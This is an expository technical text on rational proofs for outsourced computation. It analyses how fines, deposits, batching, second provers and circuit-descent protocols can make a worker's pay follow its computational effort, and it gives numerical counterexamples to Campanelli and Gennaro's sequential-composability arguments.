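Fines can reduce the expected reward for a wrong answer to zero, even when the check rarely catches errors. Under the tree protocol for counting, a prover who gives a wrong total for 1,000 bits may still collect the fee R 999 times in 1,000. If the verifier also charges a fine F whenever it catches an error, that prover's expected reward is at most 0.999R − 0.001F, which falls to zero when F is 999R. An honest prover always passes the check, so it never pays the fine. But to be sure of collecting the fine, the verifier would have to require a $9,990 deposit from a worker earning a $10 fee.

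Designers of computation markets use deposits. In *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020), the deposit is the job's estimated price multiplied by a penalty rate, which has to be high enough to deter cheating. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a client gives the same job to two cloud providers, each of which pays a deposit and forfeits it if caught cheating. If only one cheats, the honest one gets its wage, its deposit back and a bonus from the cheater's deposit.

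A prover has to deposit money for every open problem, so deposits also limit how many problems it can hold at once. This helps prevent careless work, but it shuts out honest provers with plenty of computing power and little cash, including nearly everyone who runs volunteer computing software at home.

### Limiting the number of answers

The verifier could ration problems directly by giving each prover only one string in the time that an honest count takes. The prover would then have no paid use for the effort it saved by guessing. This would restore the stand-alone case, where a large enough multiplier M makes honest counting more profitable than guessing.

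The cap has to match the prover's capacity. If it is too loose, the prover can again split its effort among several strings, and if it is too tight, a fast prover sits idle most of the time. The verifier usually can't observe capacity, and the prover has an incentive to overstate it. The cap also fails if the prover can spend the saved effort on other customers' problems.

A more basic difficulty is that a prover limited to one problem can register under a thousand names and answer "half" under each, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. To stop it, the market needs either proof that different accounts belong to different people or machines, or a fee for each new account that is higher than what the account can earn by cheating.

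Another approach is to fix the list of tasks and cap the total payment. Hartline and colleagues consider a classroom where an instructor assigns a set of exercises and the grade cannot exceed 1. One of their rules gives full marks if enough answers are right and zero otherwise. Li and colleagues likewise find that scoring tasks separately and adding up the scores can give a far weaker incentive than scoring them together. Linking the answers this way helps as long as nobody can finish one list carelessly and collect another, but a prover, unlike a student with one grade per course, can ask for the next batch.

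Economists know the general problem from piece rates, which pay workers by the number of items they finish. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when only one part of a job is easy to measure, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage may be better. By their argument, a factory that starts paying by the item should expect more items of lower quality, unless it can also check quality cheaply. But a fixed wage is a poor way to pay a prover, because the verifier can't see whether the prover is computing at all.

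### Hiring a second prover

Two provers working on the same problem can serve as a check on each other. But if the verifier pays them just for agreeing, they may agree on a default answer that neither has computed. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives the example of detecting objects in images, where both provers can answer "no object found" without communicating. Mutual honesty and mutual cheating are then both *Nash equilibria*, situations in which neither prover gains by changing its behavior alone.

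Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, remove the bad equilibrium with what they call the Minimal Refereed Mechanism. They criticize most work on rational proofs for leaving the cost of computation out of the incentives, and they define each prover's payoff as its payment minus its computing effort. The mechanism works in three steps:

1. The verifier gives the same program to two provers, Alice and Bob.
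2. Each runs it and privately reports the answer, the running time and a short digital fingerprint of the whole computation, with every intermediate state included. The fingerprint sits at the top of a tree of smaller fingerprints, so a prover can later reveal one piece of the computation and prove that it belongs to the original.
3. If the reports match, the verifier pays both provers slightly more than the computation cost them. If they differ, it follows the tree down to the first point of disagreement and checks that one step itself. A prover that passes gets roughly twice the usual payment, and one that fails gets nothing.

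Suppose the honest computation, including its fingerprints, costs 1,000, answering the verifier's questions in a dispute costs at most 20, and each prover should make a profit of 10. Each then receives 1,010 if they agree, and the winner of a dispute receives 2,060. If both planned to submit the same false report, either could do better by computing honestly and exposing the other. Kong and colleagues prove that for suitable payments, both provers compute honestly in every equilibrium. The verifier's work grows only with the logarithms of the program's running time and memory, and is needed only when the reports differ.

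The client pays for two computations, and the fingerprints multiply the work of each by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the memory used. The provers may talk to each other but must be unable to make binding promises, such as an agreement to share the winnings. A single owner operating both accounts would need no such promise, so false identities defeat this mechanism too.

The theorem covers one program. Kong and colleagues mention the case of many programs only once, to point out that the verifier could send most of them to a single prover and cut the overhead nearly in half. They put no limit on the total effort that Alice and Bob can spend across a queue of programs.

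Part of the mechanism should still work under such a limit. If Bob computes honestly, Alice's careless reports will differ from his and lose the dispute, so she earns almost nothing even from a thousand of them. The fingerprint also makes a lucky guess practically impossible, even on a yes-or-no problem.

The proof that no dishonest equilibrium exists does not carry over so easily. Suppose Alice and Bob have settled on matching false reports for a thousand problems, at an effort of 1 per problem, and each collects about a million. If Alice instead uses her whole budget of 1,000 to compute one problem honestly, she wins 2,060 and has nothing left for the other 999. The proof relies on this honest deviation being profitable, but here it earns her far less than the false reports would.

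Alice may be able to betray Bob with less computation. Kong and colleagues note that if Bob stops after the first i steps of the program, Alice can win the dispute by computing only one step more. Bob could respond by going one step beyond Alice, and so on, which would push both toward doing more of the work. The theorem leaves open whether they would end up computing every problem in full when effort is limited.

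## What does sequential composability require?

A careless answer that takes some fraction of the honest effort is not worthwhile if it earns at most that fraction of the honest reward. Campanelli and Gennaro based their definition of sequential composability on this idea, comparing one honest answer with any set of other answers that a prover could produce with the same total effort.

### The definition

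As before, R and C stand for the honest prover's expected reward and cost, and R̃ and C̃ for those of any other prover. The input follows in brackets where it matters. In the form that Campanelli and Gennaro gave in 2017, a rational proof is (ε, K)-sequentially composable for a distribution D if the following holds for every such prover and for inputs x, x₁, …, xₖ drawn from D, with k at most K:

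if C̃(x₁) + … + C̃(xₖ) ≤ C(x), then R̃(x₁) + … + R̃(xₖ) − R ≤ ε.

Whenever k answers together cost no more than one honest answer, their total reward may exceed the honest reward by at most ε. The 2015 definition is the same but has no limit K on the number of answers.

The slack ε is an amount of money, so it has to be small compared with R. Brier's rule fails badly here because the thousand announcements of "half" in the earlier example satisfy the inequality only if ε is at least 1,498.

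The definition needs the distribution D because some provers know particular answers in advance. For any given string, there is a program that has the right count written into its code and prints it without reading a single bit. If the definition had to hold on every input separately, no useful protocol could satisfy it because of such programs. They rarely help when inputs are random. Suppose D makes all strings of 1,000 bits equally likely, and a prover has stored a trillion counts. The chance that the next string is in its table is about 10⁻²⁸⁹. The slack ε covers these rare cases. But if a customer keeps sending the same ten thousand strings, the prover can soon answer from memory.

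Provers can also reuse work. If two strings differ only in the last bit, a prover that has counted one can count the other by reading two bits. Campanelli and Gennaro tie their definition to an input distribution because provers can reuse work in this way or store answers, and they take all expected rewards over the choice of input as well as the coin tosses. When the strings to be counted are random and independent, a prover has almost nothing to reuse.

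The guarantee therefore holds only on average over D. It does not cover a customer whose real inputs follow a different distribution, even if the protocol and the prover are the same.

### Proportional pay is enough

Checking every possible set of answers would be hopeless, but a condition on single answers is sufficient. Suppose that the honest prover's reward and cost are the same on every input, R and C. Suppose also that every other prover satisfies

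R̃(x)/R ≤ C̃(x)/C + ε.

The left side is the careless answer's share of the honest reward, and the fraction on the right is its share of the honest cost. Here ε is the slack on one answer. Multiply both sides by R and add up the inequalities for k answers:

R̃(x₁) + … + R̃(xₖ) ≤ R · [C̃(x₁) + … + C̃(xₖ)]/C + kRε.

If the k answers together cost at most C, the fraction is at most 1, and the total reward is at most R + kRε. This exceeds the reward for one honest answer by at most kRε, which replaces ε in the definition.

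For announcements of "half", the slack on one answer would have to be about 0.948. Over a thousand answers, kRe is then about 1,498 again, so the lemma's bound is tight in this case.

When a protocol pays a fixed fee R or nothing, the expected reward is R times the probability p̃ of being paid, and the condition becomes

p̃ ≤ C̃(x)/C + ε.

The condition in Campanelli and Gennaro's lemma allows a prover that does a tenth of the honest work to collect the fee no more than about one time in ten. A weak check that wrong answers pass 999 times in 1,000 can still meet this condition if passing that often takes 99.9 percent of the honest effort. Whether it does depends on how the protocol picks what to check.

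Proportional pay also helps when only one problem is delegated. Ignoring the slack, a prover that spends a share γ of the honest cost C earns at most γR, so its profit is at most γ(R − C). Full effort is therefore most profitable whenever R is larger than C. If counting costs 1,000 and the fee is 1,010, half the effort brings a profit of at most 5 and full effort brings 10.

The lemma requires the honest cost to be constant. Suppose some inputs take 500 units of effort and others take 1,000, but all earn the same fee R. A prover can then solve two easy inputs honestly with the effort of one hard one and earn 2R. This violates the inequality in the definition, even though every answer is correct. Problems computed by a fixed circuit avoid this because the honest prover evaluates every gate regardless of the input.

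### Why the number of answers has a limit

The excess kRε grows with the number of answers, and a prover whose answers take almost no computation can give a huge number of them with the computation needed for one honest answer. The limit K keeps the excess small. If R is 1 and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, the excess for a million answers is just under one millionth of the honest reward. For 2⁴⁰ answers, about 1.1 trillion, it equals the whole honest reward, so the definition would permit a careless prover to earn twice as much as an honest one.

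Cryptographers usually ask for a negligible ε, meaning one that eventually falls below the inverse of any polynomial in the input length. Multiplying a negligible ε by a polynomial K still gives a negligible number, so in theory the limit K can be large. The prover may answer more than K problems, but the theorem's stated slack then no longer applies. In practice, sending an answer always takes some effort, which limits how many answers the prover can send with the effort needed for one honest answer.

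### What a prover may still do

The inequality in the definition requires a careless prover's reward to be no larger than an honest prover's, so the two can be equal. This is weaker than Campanelli and Gennaro's explanation of the definition, which says that a prover who invests less computation must collect a smaller reward.

Suppose a protocol pays exactly in proportion to effort, and a prover has ten problems but only enough effort to solve one. It can solve one, return the other nine unsolved, and earn R. It can also put a tenth of its effort into each problem, with a one-in-ten chance of collecting the fee for each, and earn R on average. A prover that cares only about its expected reward has no reason to prefer the first option. The verifier pays the same on average either way, but the first option gives it one correct answer, while the second may give it ten answers that are mostly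 wrong and no way to tell which.

No payment rule with non-negative rewards can turn this tie into a strict preference for honesty. A prover can always compute one answer in full and send random values for the rest. Random values take almost no computation and cannot lower its reward, so a prover with a little effort left over does slightly better by sending them.

A small charge for each submission would break the tie. Suppose the fee for a correct answer is $10 and a random value passes one time in a million. Each random value then earns a thousandth of a cent on average, so a one-cent charge makes submitting it unprofitable. The prover that splits its effort ten ways would pay ten cents to earn what the honest prover earns for one cent. This charge is far smaller than a large deposit, but it also breaks the rule that a prover never pays.

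Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2024), in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, face a similar difficulty with provers who cannot do the honest work. In their setting, the verifier rewards a prover for knowing data that may take a lot of computation to find. They want provers who cannot carry out the search to stay away, so the reward from a dishonest run, minus its cost, should be negative. They suggest making the protocol itself require more computation, for example by having every prover, honest or not, solve a puzzle that takes many attempts.

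Another gap arises because the definition sets the budget at C, the cost of exactly one honest answer. Suppose a careless answer costs 0.6C and earns 0.95R. Two careless answers cost more than C, so the definition compares only one with an honest answer, and one earns less than R. With a budget of 3C, however, a prover could give five careless answers and earn 4.75R, while an honest prover would earn 3R. The lemma's condition excludes this case because 0.95 is much larger than 0.6. The definition alone excludes it only if "cost" means average cost. Under that reading, a prover could give the careless answer with probability 5/6 and otherwise send nothing. Each problem would cost it 0.5C on average and earn about 0.79R, so two would fit into the budget of C and earn 1.58R, which is more than R. For protocols that satisfy the lemma, it makes no difference whether "cost" means average cost.

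### Another meaning of "composition"

The 2017 paper also contains a theorem about a different kind of composition, in which a designer uses a rational proof for one function inside a proof for another.

Consider a program that tosses coins and is right at least two thirds of the time. To determine its answer, the prover runs it with many shared random strings and announces how many runs accept. The verifier can treat this as a counting problem and look at one run chosen at random. But even one run takes more computation than the verifier can do, so it needs a second rational proof, inside the first, for that run's result.

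A prover might lie about the single run to make its announced count look better. Campanelli and Gennaro prevent this by discounting the outer reward. They multiply it by Δ/(2b), where b is the most the outer proof can pay and Δ is the inner proof's reward gap, and add the inner reward in full. A prover who lies about the inner result then gains at most Δ/2 from the outer proof and loses at least Δ from the inner one.

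Discounting the outer reward makes the gap of the combined proof smaller. If both proofs pay at most 1 and both have a gap of 0.01, the outer reward shrinks by a factor of 200. A prover that is honest about the single run but wrong about the final answer may then lose only 0.00005, which becomes the gap of the combined proof. Nesting several proofs shrinks the gap further, and the extended theorem covers only a constant number of them.

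This theorem does not include costs or effort budgets. It covers one problem whose proof has several parts, while sequential composability covers many separate problems that compete for the same effort. The outer proof in the example may use Brier's rule to pay the prover, so a proof built with the composition theorem need not be sequentially composable.

### The Unique Inner State Assumption

To use the lemma, one has to show that a prover who does a tenth of the work rarely gets paid more than a tenth of the time. This requires some assumption about the function f. If a method that took a tenth of the work computed f correctly nearly always, no check of the answer could make the prover do the full computation.

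Belenkiy and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2008. Their "boss" hands out jobs, rechecks a random fraction c of the answers, and fines contractors whose answers are wrong. Suppose the boss rechecks one answer in ten, and a contractor has a method that takes little computation and is right 99 times in 100. The boss catches that contractor once in a thousand jobs on average, so the fine has to be 999 times the reward to cancel the method's expected reward. Contractors must have enough credit to cover a possible fine before they get a job, and few could have that much.

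Their solution was to check how the contractor had reached its answer. They define the *inner state* of a computation as a record of every elementary step, with its inputs and outputs, plus a description of the algorithm. The contractor sends its answer with a fingerprint of this record, made with a cryptographic hash function. Kong and colleagues' later mechanism uses a similar fingerprint. When the boss checks, it reruns the prescribed program and compares fingerprints. A fine of ten times the reward is then enough at the same rate of checking.

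The argument rests on what they call the Unique Inner State Assumption. For inputs from a distribution D, any algorithm whose average cost is a share γ of the full cost produces the correct inner state with probability at most

γ + (1 − γ)ε,

where ε is negligible. A contractor can always reach γ by lottery, running the full program with probability γ and sending nonsense otherwise. The assumption is that no cleverer plan does noticeably better. Belenkiy and colleagues then prove that the same bound holds for the fingerprint, with a slightly different negligible term, if the hash function behaves like a truly random one.

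Campanelli and Gennaro adopt the assumption but apply it to the correct value f(x) rather than the whole inner state. This version fits the lemma directly. Suppose the verifier recomputed f(x) itself and paid R only for a matching answer. A prover spending a share γ of the honest cost would be paid with probability at most γ + (1 − γ)ε, which is at most γ + ε. The payments would therefore be sequentially composable, although the verifier would save no work.

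The version for answers is a much stronger assumption. An inner state contains the final answer, so anyone who can produce the right inner state can also produce the right answer, but someone who can produce the right answer may not be able to produce the right inner state.

### Where the assumption fails

Several kinds of function violate the version for answers. The table below assumes the same perfect verifier, which recomputes everything and pays R only for a correct answer. The figures are illustrative, and the last column gives the prover's reward for each amount C it spends.

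| Method | Share of honest cost | Chance of a right answer | Smallest ε that allows it | Reward per C spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on a yes-or-no problem | 0.1% | 50% | 0.50 | 500R |
| Rule of thumb | 10% | 95% | 0.94 | 9.5R |
| Faster exact method | 50% | 100% | 1 | 2R |
| Batch of 1,024 products | 26% | 100% | 1 | 3.8R |

On yes-or-no problems ε must be about one half, so the slack kRε is worth half a fee per answer. ε must be even larger when one answer is more likely than the other, as with the electronic coins, which are mostly valid. The assumption therefore requires functions with many possible answers, none of them likely. A random guess at a 40-bit value is right with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the figure used above for ε. Even counting the heads in a series of coin tosses falls short, because the most likely count comes up too often.

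Requiring a long answer does not protect against a good rule of thumb. Many practical computations spend most of their effort on unusual cases, and a program that skips those cases may almost always be right. The 0.94 in the table is far too large to be useful as a slack. The assumption also covers every possible algorithm, including ones not yet invented, so a verifier cannot confirm it by testing known shortcuts.

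The faster exact method produces no wrong answers. A prover that computes f at half the usual cost can deliver two correct answers for C and earn 2R. This violates the definition, even though most customers would be pleased to have such a prover, because the definition compares only reward and cost, regardless of whether the answers are correct. A thousand lucky guesses violate it for the same reason.

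The last row concerns work shared between problems. Suppose each problem is to multiply the same known matrix, with 1,024 rows and columns, by a new vector of 1,024 numbers. Solving 1,024 such problems one at a time takes about 1.07 billion multiplications. A prover that has all the vectors at once can make them the columns of a second matrix and multiply the two matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method does this with only about 282 million multiplications, though it uses more additions.

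The prover can still make this saving when the vectors are drawn independently, because the problems share the matrix. The assumption concerns the computation needed for a single input, so it could hold for one vector and still not cover a batch. The lemma needs its inequality to hold for every answer, including answers whose computation the prover has shared across a batch. A verifier could block this particular saving by releasing each vector only after receiving the previous answer.

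The original assumption about inner states holds up better in all four cases. A guesser who says "valid" still has no fingerprint to send. A rule of thumb, a faster method or Strassen's method passes through different intermediate values from the prescribed program, so its fingerprint is wrong. But requiring a fingerprint also prevents a contractor from using a better program, even one whose answers are always correct. The boss can check the fingerprint only by running the prescribed program from start to finish.

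The main protocol in the 2017 paper decides yes-or-no questions. The assumption about how hard it is to guess answers is useless for such questions, so Campanelli and Gennaro replace it in this protocol with an assumption about how hard it is to guess a machine's intermediate states.

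## Which protocols make payment follow work?

Brier's rule pays most of the reward for very little work. A fixed fee R after a small check can do better, because a careless prover's chance of passing may rise in proportion to the work it has done. Campanelli and Gennaro analyze four protocols and argue that, under certain assumptions, each meets their lemma's condition that payment be proportional to work. Two of these arguments, as stated, fail the numerical tests below, which are not from the literature.

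### Checking one gate in a table

The simplest protocol is Azar's gate table, in which the prover writes down a value for every gate, including the input bits, and the verifier pays R if one randomly chosen entry passes its check. The prover must finish the table before it learns which gate the verifier will check, so Campanelli and Gennaro assume a trusted storage service that prevents the prover from changing its entries. For a circuit of 100,000 gates, the verifier then needs only about 17 coin tosses to pick a gate and reads at most three entries, the gate's own value and the values of its two inputs.

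Azar proves that a verifier running in logarithmic time can handle any function that a program can compute in polynomial time, as long as the verifier can quickly look up which gates feed which. He also covers a verifier that can only confirm whether one gate feeds another. This verifier picks three gates at random, runs a check if the second and third feed the first, and otherwise pays nothing. Honesty still earns the most, but with 100,000 gates the verifier runs a check only about once in ten billion problems.

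Whether payment follows work depends on what counts as work for the prover. Campanelli and Gennaro first suppose that all the effort goes into writing down the entries. A prover that fills in s of the S entries then does s/S of the honest prover's work. A blank entry never passes, so the prover collects the fee at most s/S of the time. The bound on expected pay is therefore exactly proportional to work, with no slack and no assumption about how hard the values are to guess. Measuring work this way can be reasonable, since sending a value over a network can take more effort than computing one AND gate.

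When expected pay is proportional to work, a prover can earn as much from two half-finished tables as from one full table. If the verifier checks one randomly chosen gate, a prover that fills in only the half of the table nearest the inputs passes half the time. Two such tables earn R on average, the same as one full table, but neither contains an answer. The verifier can remove this tie by checking two independently drawn gates. A half-finished table then passes a quarter of the time, so two of them earn R/2 on average. The second check means the verifier reads six entries instead of three.

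Suppose that writing is free and each gate costs a dollar to compute. Campanelli and Gennaro say the proof then needs a further assumption, which limits the prover's ability to guess the right value of a gate. This assumption would not be enough, because the check only tests whether neighboring entries agree, and false entries can agree too.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 input gates and 99,000 AND, OR and XOR gates. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) The prover fills the table with 0s. The AND, OR and XOR gates all pass, because each outputs 0 when both its inputs are 0. An input gate fails only if its true bit is 1. The table therefore passes at least 99 percent of checks, and 99.5 percent if half the input bits are 1. A hundred such tables earn at least 99R without any computation.

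A NOT gate would expose the zeros, since it turns a 0 into a 1. The prover can avoid this by evaluating the circuit honestly once, on any input, and submitting the same table for every later problem. The entries agree with one another because they come from a real computation, though on the wrong input, so again only the input gates can fail.

The stand-alone guarantee still holds, because a wrong output costs the prover at least R/100,000 on average and the verifier can scale up the fee. With a queue of problems, scaling up the fee doesn't help, just as it didn't under Brier's rule.

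### Recomputing one answer out of many

A verifier that can occasionally compute f can use a more robust protocol, which Campanelli and Gennaro adapt from the random double-checking of Belenkiy and colleagues by dropping the fines. The prover sends m answers together. The verifier picks one at random, recomputes it, and pays R for the whole batch if the results match.

Suppose the prover does a fraction γᵢ of the full work for the i-th answer. Under the Unique Inner State Assumption, that answer is right with probability at most about γᵢ. The verifier is equally likely to pick each answer, so the prover collects the fee with probability at most the average of the γᵢ, plus a small slack ε. That average is the prover's total work divided by the work needed for m honest answers. Payment therefore follows total work across the batch, however the prover divides it.

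If a batch has 100 answers that each cost 1,000 to compute, and the fee is 101,000, a prover that fakes one answer saves 1,000 but loses 1,010 on average. The verifier's computation costs 1,000 per batch, or 10 per answer. To keep its work to a fraction δ of computing every answer, it needs batches of at least 1/δ answers. With a batch of one, it does all the work itself, which is why Campanelli and Gennaro call this verifier efficient only in an amortized sense.

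Batches work poorly with small provers. A volunteer who can compute only 30 of the 100 answers can send junk for the other 70 and still collect the whole fee three times in ten. The volunteer's average pay is proportional to the work done, but the verifier receives mostly wrong answers. To prevent this, the verifier would have to match the batch size to the prover's capacity, which it usually can't observe.

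The protocol also relies on an assumption that is weak for yes-or-no problems. A prover that tosses a coin for each of 100 such answers passes half the time. Khouzani, Pham and Cid see incentives as an alternative to cryptographic checking for less critical computations, where contractors are lazy rather than malicious. A batch of hard-to-guess answers from a contractor with ample capacity would fit that description.

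### Following one path through a circuit

Campanelli and Gennaro wanted a verifier that saves work even on a single problem. Their main 2015 protocol generalizes the path through the addition tree that they used for counting, and it applies to any circuit of depth d whose gates each take two inputs.

1. The prover evaluates the circuit on x and sends the output.
2. The prover sends the two values that feed the output gate. The verifier applies the gate to them and pays nothing if the result differs from the claimed output.
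3. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two values. The prover sends the two values that feed the gate it came from, and the verifier checks them in the same way.
4. They continue downward until they reach a gate that reads the input directly. The verifier compares both of its inputs with x and pays R if they match.

The protocol takes at most d rounds, where d is the circuit's depth. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* bounds the verifier's work by O(d), at most a constant times the depth, for circuits whose layout the verifier can look up quickly. The prover does almost no extra work because it only sends values it computes anyway. An honest prover receives the same amount, R, every time, whereas its payment under Brier's rule can vary.

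The protocol has a reward gap of at least 2⁻ᵈR. If the output is wrong, at least one of the two values that feed it must be wrong, because two correct values would have produced the correct output. The verifier picks one of the two by coin toss, so it picks a wrong value with probability at least one half. The same reasoning applies at every gate below, so with probability at least 2⁻ᵈ the verifier follows wrong values to the bottom, where it compares them with x and refuses to pay. This probability is in fact at least 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾, because the verifier checks both inputs of the last gate and a path through d gates therefore involves only d − 1 coin tosses.

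Depth therefore has to stay small. At depth 10 a wrong answer costs the prover at least a thousandth of the fee, but at depth 100 the guaranteed loss is about 10⁻³⁰ of it. The gap is at least one over a polynomial only if the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

The values also have to be hard to guess, and in the counting problem they are not. Suppose a string has 1,024 bits, three tenths of them ones in random positions. A prover that reads nothing can claim a total of 0 and send zeros at every gate. All the sums agree, and the prover passes whenever the two bits at the end of the path are both 0, which happens about 49 percent of the time. This is better for the verifier than Brier's rule, under which a blind answer earns about 95 percent of the honest reward, but payment is still far from proportional to the work. If the verifier makes ten descents and pays only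 when all of them pass, this guess succeeds about 8 times in 10,000.

From here on, suppose the tree adds up 1,024 long random numbers, so guessing is hopeless. It has 1,023 additions in ten levels, with 512 at the bottom and one at the top.

### The prover's best plan

A prover that puts in too little effort to compute the whole tree has to choose which additions to compute. Campanelli and Gennaro have it work level by level from the bottom. If it completes the lowest three levels, it does 512 + 256 + 128 = 896 additions, or 87.6 percent of the work, and then invents the results of the additions above them.

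When the descent reaches a gate just above the computed levels, the prover reports one of its inputs truthfully and adjusts the other to make the sum fit. If the coin flip selects the true value, the prover can answer every later question correctly. If it selects the false one, the prover does the same thing one level lower. The verifier catches the prover only if the coin flip selects the false value three times in a row, so the prover passes 87.5 percent of the time. Payment is very slightly less than proportional to work. This also holds if the prover computes only the bottom level, which takes 50.05 percent of the work and earns 50 percent of the fee.

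A verifier could choose the number of descents, r, without considering the prover's plan. Any attempt computes at least one of the C gates, so it is enough for every wrong answer to pass with probability at most 1/C. Campanelli and Gennaro's general condition for r descents is (1 − 2⁻ᵈ)ʳ ≤ 1/C. For this tree, d is 10 and C is 1,023, so r is about 7,100. At ten gates per descent, the verifier would check about 71,000 gates, while computing the whole tree directly takes 1,023 additions.

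Campanelli and Gennaro restrict the circuits so that fewer descents are enough. They call a circuit *regular* if its gates lie in layers and every gate takes inputs from two different gates. For regular circuits, they argue that no plan beats working level by level. A prover that has computed one tall subcircuit and several short ones can give up the top gate of the tall one, leaving two subcircuits that are each one level shorter. It can then use the saved effort to compute a gate that joins two of the short ones. By their calculation, this raises the chance of passing whenever the dismantled subcircuit was the taller, so the prover should repeat the swap until all its subcircuits have the same height.

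That calculation includes unnecessary work. The level-by-level prover computes both inputs of a gate and then lies about one of them, so it could skip computing that one. If it computes only one addition in each of the 256 pairs at the bottom of the tree, reports that value truthfully and adjusts the other, it passes half the time with a quarter of the work.

More generally, a prover that lies about the output must also lie along at least one path to the bottom of the tree. The verifier follows one of the 512 paths at random, with equal probability. A prover that lies along a single path can skip all ten additions on it and compute the other 1,013. A prover that lies along 64 evenly spread paths skips 319 additions and passes as often as the prover that computed the lowest three levels in full.

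| Additions the prover computes | Number | Share of effort | Passes one descent | Passes six descents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest three levels | 896 | 87.6% | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| One in each bottom pair | 256 | 25.0% | 50% | 1.6% |
| All but 64 paths | 704 | 68.8% | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| All but one path | 1,013 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 98.8% |

With one descent, payment doesn't follow work. Four answers that use one addition from each bottom pair take 1,024 additions in total, one more than a single honest answer, and earn 2R. A prover that gives these answers does all its computing before the verifier's first question, so it belongs to the class that Campanelli and Gennaro's theorem covers.

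Increasing the number of descents to six solves the problem, because every plan in the last column then passes less often than its share of effort. Six is the smallest number that works against every such plan on this tree, since five descents narrowly fail to deter the prover that skips one path.

This affects the paper's main application, the fast Fourier transform, which converts a list of n numbers into its frequency components. Campanelli and Gennaro note that many volunteer computing projects use it. The circuit for a single component has log₂ n layers that halve in size toward the output, just like the addition tree. They conclude that a constant number of descents is enough, however long the list, and this is true if the prover works level by level. But if the prover skips one path, the number of descents has to be at least about half of log₂ n, or six for a list of 1,024 numbers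 and eleven for about a million. The verifier still does little work, since eleven descents through 20 layers check 220 gates in a circuit of about a million.

Circuits that use the same value more than once can be worse than trees. Suppose the output gate adds the results of a 511-gate tree and a narrow 17-gate tower. The tower has two gates in each layer and one at the top, and each layer reads both values from the layer below. This circuit meets the definition of a regular circuit. A prover that computes only the tower does 3 percent of the work, reports the tower's value truthfully, and passes half the time.

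Campanelli and Gennaro also consider a case where most of a circuit's gates lie at the bottom. The circuit takes two polynomials, given by their values at n points, multiplies their matching coefficients, and adds up the products. The standard circuit uses n log₂ n gates for two Fourier transforms and only about n more for the products and sums. For n = 1,024, that is 10,240 gates for the transforms and 1,025 for the rest. A prover that does only the transforms saves 9 percent of the work per problem, and after ten problems it has saved enough work to answer an eleventh the same way. Their verifier therefore runs many descents on every answer, recomputes one answer in each group of about log₂ n, and pays for the group only if all the checks succeed. Campanelli and Gennaro assume that the prover puts the same effort into every answer.

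Researchers have also used the descent in larger systems. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* applies it to evaluating a polynomial, using a circuit whose depth is logarithmic in the polynomial's degree. The verifier looks up only the few coefficients at the end of its path instead of reading the whole list.

### Adding up right and wrong answers

Even with enough descents, one step in the 2015 proof needs repair. Let γ be the prover's share of the honest effort. By the Unique Inner State Assumption, the prover gives the right answer, and so collects R, with probability at most γ + (1 − γ)ε. If it gives a wrong answer, the descents limit its probability of collecting R to at most γ. The proof then bounds the expected reward "either way" by (γ + ε)R.

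But a prover can earn in both ways. If it is right with probability q and otherwise passes with probability γ, it collects the fee with probability

q + (1 − q)γ.

Substituting the largest q that the assumption allows gives 2γ − γ² + (1 − γ)²ε, which is at most 2γ − γ² + ε. At half effort, this is about 0.75 instead of 0.5. At a tenth of the effort, it is 0.19, so ten such answers could earn 1.9R for the effort of one honest answer. Ignoring the slack ε, the total can approach 2R but never exceeds it.

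A prover could reach this bound if a shortcut used half the gates, always gave the right answer on half of all inputs, and never did on the others. This shortcut satisfies the assumption exactly, because half the effort gives the right answer half the time. On the remaining inputs, the prover has still computed half the gates. If those gates let it pass half the time, it collects 0.75R on average over all inputs.

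Without such a shortcut, the prover can't use the same effort twice. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to compute the whole circuit or half of it. It earns R for the whole circuit and at most R/2 for half, so its average pay stays proportional to its average work.

The gap therefore closes under a stronger assumption about each run, not just the average: a run that does less than C work gives the right answer with probability at most ε. Every run then either does the full work or almost certainly gives a wrong answer, which passes with probability at most the fraction of the full work that the run did. Averaging over runs gives γ + ε, as the proof needs. The assumption is plausible for a sum of 1,024 long random numbers, since every number affects the total and no method can combine them in fewer than 1,023 additions of two values. It is much less plausible for programs with many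 easy inputs.

### Halving a program's run

Many useful programs have no shallow circuit. In 2017 Campanelli and Gennaro gave a protocol that needs no circuit, for programs that run for a long time but need little memory. It works with *configurations*, complete snapshots of a computer's internal state, its position in the input and the contents of its memory at one moment. The verifier knows the program and the first configuration.

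1. The prover runs the program and sends the last snapshot, which shows the answer, and the number of steps N.
2. The prover sends the snapshot from the middle of the run.
3. The verifier tosses a coin to choose the first or second half, and the prover sends the snapshot from the middle of that half.
4. They keep halving until two neighboring snapshots remain. The verifier checks that one step of the program leads from the earlier to the later, and pays R if it does.

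If the last snapshot is wrong, at least one of the run's two halves must contain an invalid step, so the coin picks a faulty half with probability at least 1/2. After log₂ N halvings, the verifier reaches an invalid step with probability at least 1/N, so the reward gap is at least R/N.

For a program that runs in polynomial time with memory S(n), the protocol takes O(log n) rounds, and the verifier's time is O(S(n) log n). For example, if a program has 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and snapshots of 1,000 bits, the verifier reads 21 snapshots, or 21,000 bits, over 20 rounds and carries out a single step. When the memory is much smaller than the input, the verifier finishes in less time than it would take to read the whole input.

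This stand-alone result covers every deterministic program of this kind, whatever its structure. Campanelli and Gennaro note that no rational proof with so fast a verifier was previously known for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with polylogarithmic memory (at most some fixed power of log n). For programs with logarithmic memory, earlier work needed about log² n rounds.

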